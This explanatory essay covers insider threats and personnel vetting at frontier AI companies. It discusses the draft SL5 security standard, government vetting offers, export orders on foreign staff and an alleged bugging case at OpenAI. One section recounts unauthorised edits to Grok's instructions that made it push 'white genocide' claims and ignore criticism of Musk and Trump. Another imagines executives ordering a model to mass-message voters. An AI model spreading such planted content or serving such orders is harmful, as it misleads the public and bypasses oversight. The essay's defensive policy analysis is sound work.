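No leading AI company appears to limit how long its chief executive can serve. Anthropic disclosed unusually detailed rules for its directors when it filed to go public in October 2026. Its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Once most of the founders have gone and their special shares no longer exist, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year.

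These terms limit how long a director can serve only if something prevents re-election. With staggered elections, replacing a majority of the board normally takes two annual votes. This protects the company from a hostile takeover, but it also makes it harder to remove directors who should be replaced. Facebook adopted a similar plan when it went public in 2012, with staggered terms to begin once Mark Zuckerberg and other early shareholders lost their majority of the votes.

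The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors serve one-year terms, but they elect their own successors. The trust's governing agreement was still secret in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether it limited re-election. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company about new members and have no financial stake in it. Even so, people who choose their own successors tend to choose people who think like them, so the whole group's views could shift in the same direction over time.

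Vacant seats can matter as much as long terms. In October, loops reported that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. The trust's appointees therefore had three of the six votes, and the chief executive, who is also a director, could usually break a tie. A deadline for filling seats would help, and an outside body would make the appointment if the trustees missed it.

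Trustees could instead serve a single six-year term, with one or two leaving each year. Outside bodies could draw up a list of qualified people, and a lottery could fill some of the places from it. For founders, an expiry date on their special votes would probably be more realistic than a limit on their years as executives. Investors would have to insist on the date before buying shares.

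## Matching scrutiny to access at AI companies

A company can't interview, monitor and rotate every employee with equal care, so it has to decide which jobs warrant the most scrutiny. The US government grades each job by the harm its holder could do and vets candidates to match.

Suppose a thorough check costs $20,000 and halves an employee's 0.1% chance of betraying the company in the next year. The check then prevents, on average, 0.05% of the damage the employee could do, so it pays for itself within the year only if that damage exceeds $40 million. A recruiter probably couldn't do that much. For an administrator whose betrayal could lose the company a model worth $10 billion, the same check would be worth $5 million. The loss of privacy is another reason not to check the recruiter.

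According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, agencies set the level of vetting for a job before they choose a candidate. This makes it harder for managers to invent a stricter test for someone they dislike. Some people who pass still get no access to secrets until their work requires it.

The damage someone could do is hard to estimate, so the most complete scheme for AI companies grades jobs mainly by access to model weights and the systems that protect them. This is easier to administer, but some people can do great harm without access to the weights.

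### The draft SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND described five levels of security for AI companies. A company at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of rules for reaching that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing, though the contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

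Under the draft, a company would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for staff with ordinary corporate access to level 5 for custodians of the model weights.

| Sensitivity level | Main checks and duties |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks, standard confidentiality agreement |
| 3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
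| 4 | Also undergo an interview, have references interviewed, and give notice of travel |
| 5 | Also accept intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The draft's "Private SF-86" form is modeled on the questionnaire for government clearances but relies on sources that a private company can legally use. Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if monitoring found a problem or someone moved to a more sensitive job.

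The difference between an 18-month and a 13-month interval is fairly small. On average, a new problem would go unexamined for nine months at the lowest level and six and a half at the highest. Both intervals are much shorter than the five years between the government's old reviews. But the form collects facts such as debts and foreign contacts, so it would rarely detect value drift.

Two authorised people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian, would have to approve each operation on the weights. Software would enforce this, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Only custodians could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

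Two-person rules need a lot of staff. Keeping two custodians in one secure area around the clock takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks (2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4), not counting cover for holidays and illness. A company with several sites might need dozens of custodians, any of whom might betray it, so careful vetting matters more than it would if one trusted pair could do the job.

The draft also includes a physical limit on the speed of the connection out of the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief could not copy a model quickly. This limit doesn't depend on trusting anyone. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a speed, but at one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days.

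### Where private vetting falls short

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it can ever be enough for SL5. They think companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They haven't worked out how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard.

Vetting is difficult for a company partly because it can't search intelligence files and has less power than a government to make people tell the truth. Someone who lies on the government's form can go to prison, while someone who lies on a company's mainly risks losing the job.

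*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are not enough to guard against foreign recruitment and other insider threats. These checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they miss debts and contacts with foreign intelligence services. As evidence, the paper cites North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit.

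These cases call for different remedies. A careful identity check might have stopped the North Koreans. The engineer began copying files about three years after joining Google, so a deeper check at hiring might well have found nothing, and limits on copying would probably have helped more.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 AI and security leaders to rank possible projects. Adapting government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. That seems about right, because background checks can remove some risks but can't reliably identify a determined spy.

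A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at about level 3 today. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 will take at least five years, with government support, while the task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach SL5.

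### What developers say about insiders

The leading developers describe insider risk in quite different ways, judging by the documents that Delaney and colleagues cite:

- Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It made much the same admission in August, though it requires two people to approve access to the weights.
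- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders and misaligned models.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. These concern the model's behavior more than the staff's.

OpenAI's aim is the most ambitious, but outsiders can't tell from an aim whether the company meets it. Anthropic's admission is more useful because outsiders can ask each year whether the company has closed the particular gap it admitted.

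The law does little to make companies raise their standards. California and New York require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing the risks of using their models internally, but set no minimum for what the plan must contain. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many people have each kind of access, how many can use models with reduced safety filters, and how many staff they have flagged. They acknowledge that this goes beyond current practice. The figures would still be useful, because a regulator could compare companies and notice if the number of people able to copy model weights had doubled in a year.

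### The government's offer

In early June 2026 President Trump offered AI companies some of the help they lack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses together and "assisting with personnel vetting", but they did not have to include vetting, and no company had to join one.

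Government help could fix some weaknesses in vetting, since an agency may know that an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. But the memorandum doesn't specify what the checks would cover or how an employee could challenge a result, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep sensitive evidence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect informants, but the company could not tell a warning about a spy from a warning about someone who had criticised the president. As with other suspensions, an outside panel should see the evidence before the company does anything permanent.

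### Foreign staff and the export order

On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach. It told Anthropic that the company needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign staff working in the United States, because American export law treats showing them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on June 30 after negotiations.

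The order applied to only two models and lasted less than three weeks, but nothing prevents another like it. Just Security reports an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. A similar order would therefore affect fewer than 70%, but it could still stop much of a company's research.

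Nationality is also a poor way to find dangerous people. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 staff are foreign nationals, and 0.3% of them would betray it, compared with 0.1% of the others. Excluding all foreign nationals would remove an average of 1.2 dangerous people and about 399 harmless ones, or 332 harmless people for each dangerous one. The other 600 staff would still include an average of 0.6 dangerous people, a third of the original total.

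Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct. One American arms-export rule already allows some transfers if an employer screens staff for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens. Under its proposal, most AI staff would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation.

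Judging employees by their foreign contacts could easily become judging them by nationality. An engineer born in China who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. A fairer rule would count contacts with officials and state-owned companies, undisclosed payments, and attempts to recruit her, but not ordinary family life. If a government threatened her parents, she would need to feel safe telling her employer.

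The law doesn't yet allow companies to ignore nationality altogether. They may need a separate license for each Chinese citizen who works with controlled technology, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse them. Just Security suggests excluding these employees only from particular tests, such as those meant to draw weapons information out of a model. This still disadvantages people because of where they were born, but far less than barring them from a company's best models would.

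### California's law on background reports

Many of the leading AI companies are based in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that buys a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. Just Security proposes that Congress override the procedural requirements for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

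Lyons has a point, since a spy could learn from the report what investigators had missed. But the right to a copy also protects innocent candidates, who may be the only people who can tell that an investigator has confused them with someone else. Congress could let companies withhold the few passages that would reveal a source or a method, provided an independent reviewer saw them. Candidates would still get everything about their debts, jobs and criminal records.

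### The recorder at OpenAI

The case of the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder is a useful test of these schemes, although no court has ruled on the allegations. According to the Department of Justice, the engineer joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the executive conference room where staff found the recorder. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around September 28, 2026, two days before staff found it.

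Prosecutors also allege that he asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars, and that security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said they had found dozens of meeting recordings, along with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content.

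The purpose of the recordings is still disputed. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the former OpenAI worker for an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). His lawyers say he has lived in the United States for 15 years, has been a permanent resident since 2020 and was about to be interviewed for citizenship. He pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

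On November 24 a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing was set for December 3.

If the allegations are true, the draft SL5 Standard might have helped, depending on the engineer's sensitivity level. Only staff at level 3 and above must report foreign contacts between screenings. His first rescreening would have been due in August 2026 at level 5, the month before OpenAI found the recorder, but not until January 2027 at level 1. A person planning to record executives might well have left the royal contact off the form, but discovering the omission would have given OpenAI a reason to suspend his access.

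It would have been much harder to plant a recorder under the rules that only custodians may enter secure areas unescorted and that two authorised people must always be present, but only if the conference room counted as a secure area. Thiergart and colleagues define secure areas as places where people may process or store protected information, and it's unclear whether that includes a room where executives only talk. In a follow-up to its work on model weights, RAND notes that research insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company that bases scrutiny on access to weights could therefore leave its meeting rooms unprotected even if it guards its servers closely.

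An order like the one in June would not have covered this engineer, because export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Excluding every Saudi would have kept him out, along with every loyal Saudi employee. A locked door and frequent searches for hidden devices would have been cheaper than either policy and would work against insiders of any nationality.

### The change to Grok's instructions

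On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised, broke its policies and bypassed its review process.

xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made that change without getting approval.

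After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI didn't name the person responsible, so outsiders can't tell whether better vetting would have helped.

Nobody stole or altered any weights, so a scheme based on access to weights might have given the person who made the change a low sensitivity level. But a few sentences of instructions can affect what millions of people read. A company that graded jobs by possible damage would give a fairly high level to people who can edit those instructions, even if they couldn't copy the model.

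The most useful part of the SL5 draft here is its technical enforcement, which would let only tested and cryptographically signed code run on the systems that hold the weights. If xAI had required two people's signatures before Grok would load new instructions, the person who made the change could not have bypassed the review alone, unless they were able to switch off the signature check. Switching off the check therefore needs two people as well.

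### People who are allowed to give the order

The draft SL5 Standard aims to keep models secret, free of tampering and available. These aims address theft and sabotage well, but a leader can misuse a model without violating any of them.

Suppose a chief executive tells two level 5 custodians to have an unreleased model write every voter in a close election a personal message supporting a candidate who has promised not to regulate the company. Both custodians approve the request, the logs are complete and the weights never leave the building. The company has followed every security rule, and the order might be legal.

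Grading by access can also underrate the people at the top. On a strict reading, a chief executive who never opens the systems that hold the weights could get a lower sensitivity level than the administrators who carry out the orders. The company's secure areas would be certified by its security chief, who usually depends on the chief executive for their job. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and it almost certainly doesn't for checks on the chief executive.

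Tighter security can make misuse by leaders easier to hide. When a company divides its work into compartments and restricts what former staff may say, fewer people learn what a model is being used for. A company has good reason to adopt these measures because they keep secrets from spies, but it should exempt reports to its board and to regulators from every confidentiality agreement, and give the board its own access to the logs.

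Memorandum 11 raises a similar problem with officials. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. This would guard against the danger of a supplier switching off such a system in the middle of a battle, but it would also remove one way to stop an official who is misusing the system. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but does not require anyone to vet the people who give the orders.

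Recent hiring suggests that companies worry mainly about foreign spies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia hired 71 people between them for counterintelligence work in 2026. There seems to be no similar count of people hired to check how executives use the models. The two jobs can overlap, as at Nvidia, where the suspected foreign contact was close to the chief executive. But counterintelligence staff look for people working for someone else, which may not describe an executive who uses a model to gain power.

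A company could correct part of this by grading each job by what its holder can order others to do, as well as what they can access directly. The chief executive would be at level 5, with the same disclosure form, interviews and duty to report foreign contacts as a custodian, and the board would choose the investigator. An executive with no debts and no suspicious contacts would still pass, so the board would also need to decide which uses of a model require its approval and have the custodians refuse those uses until the board approves them.
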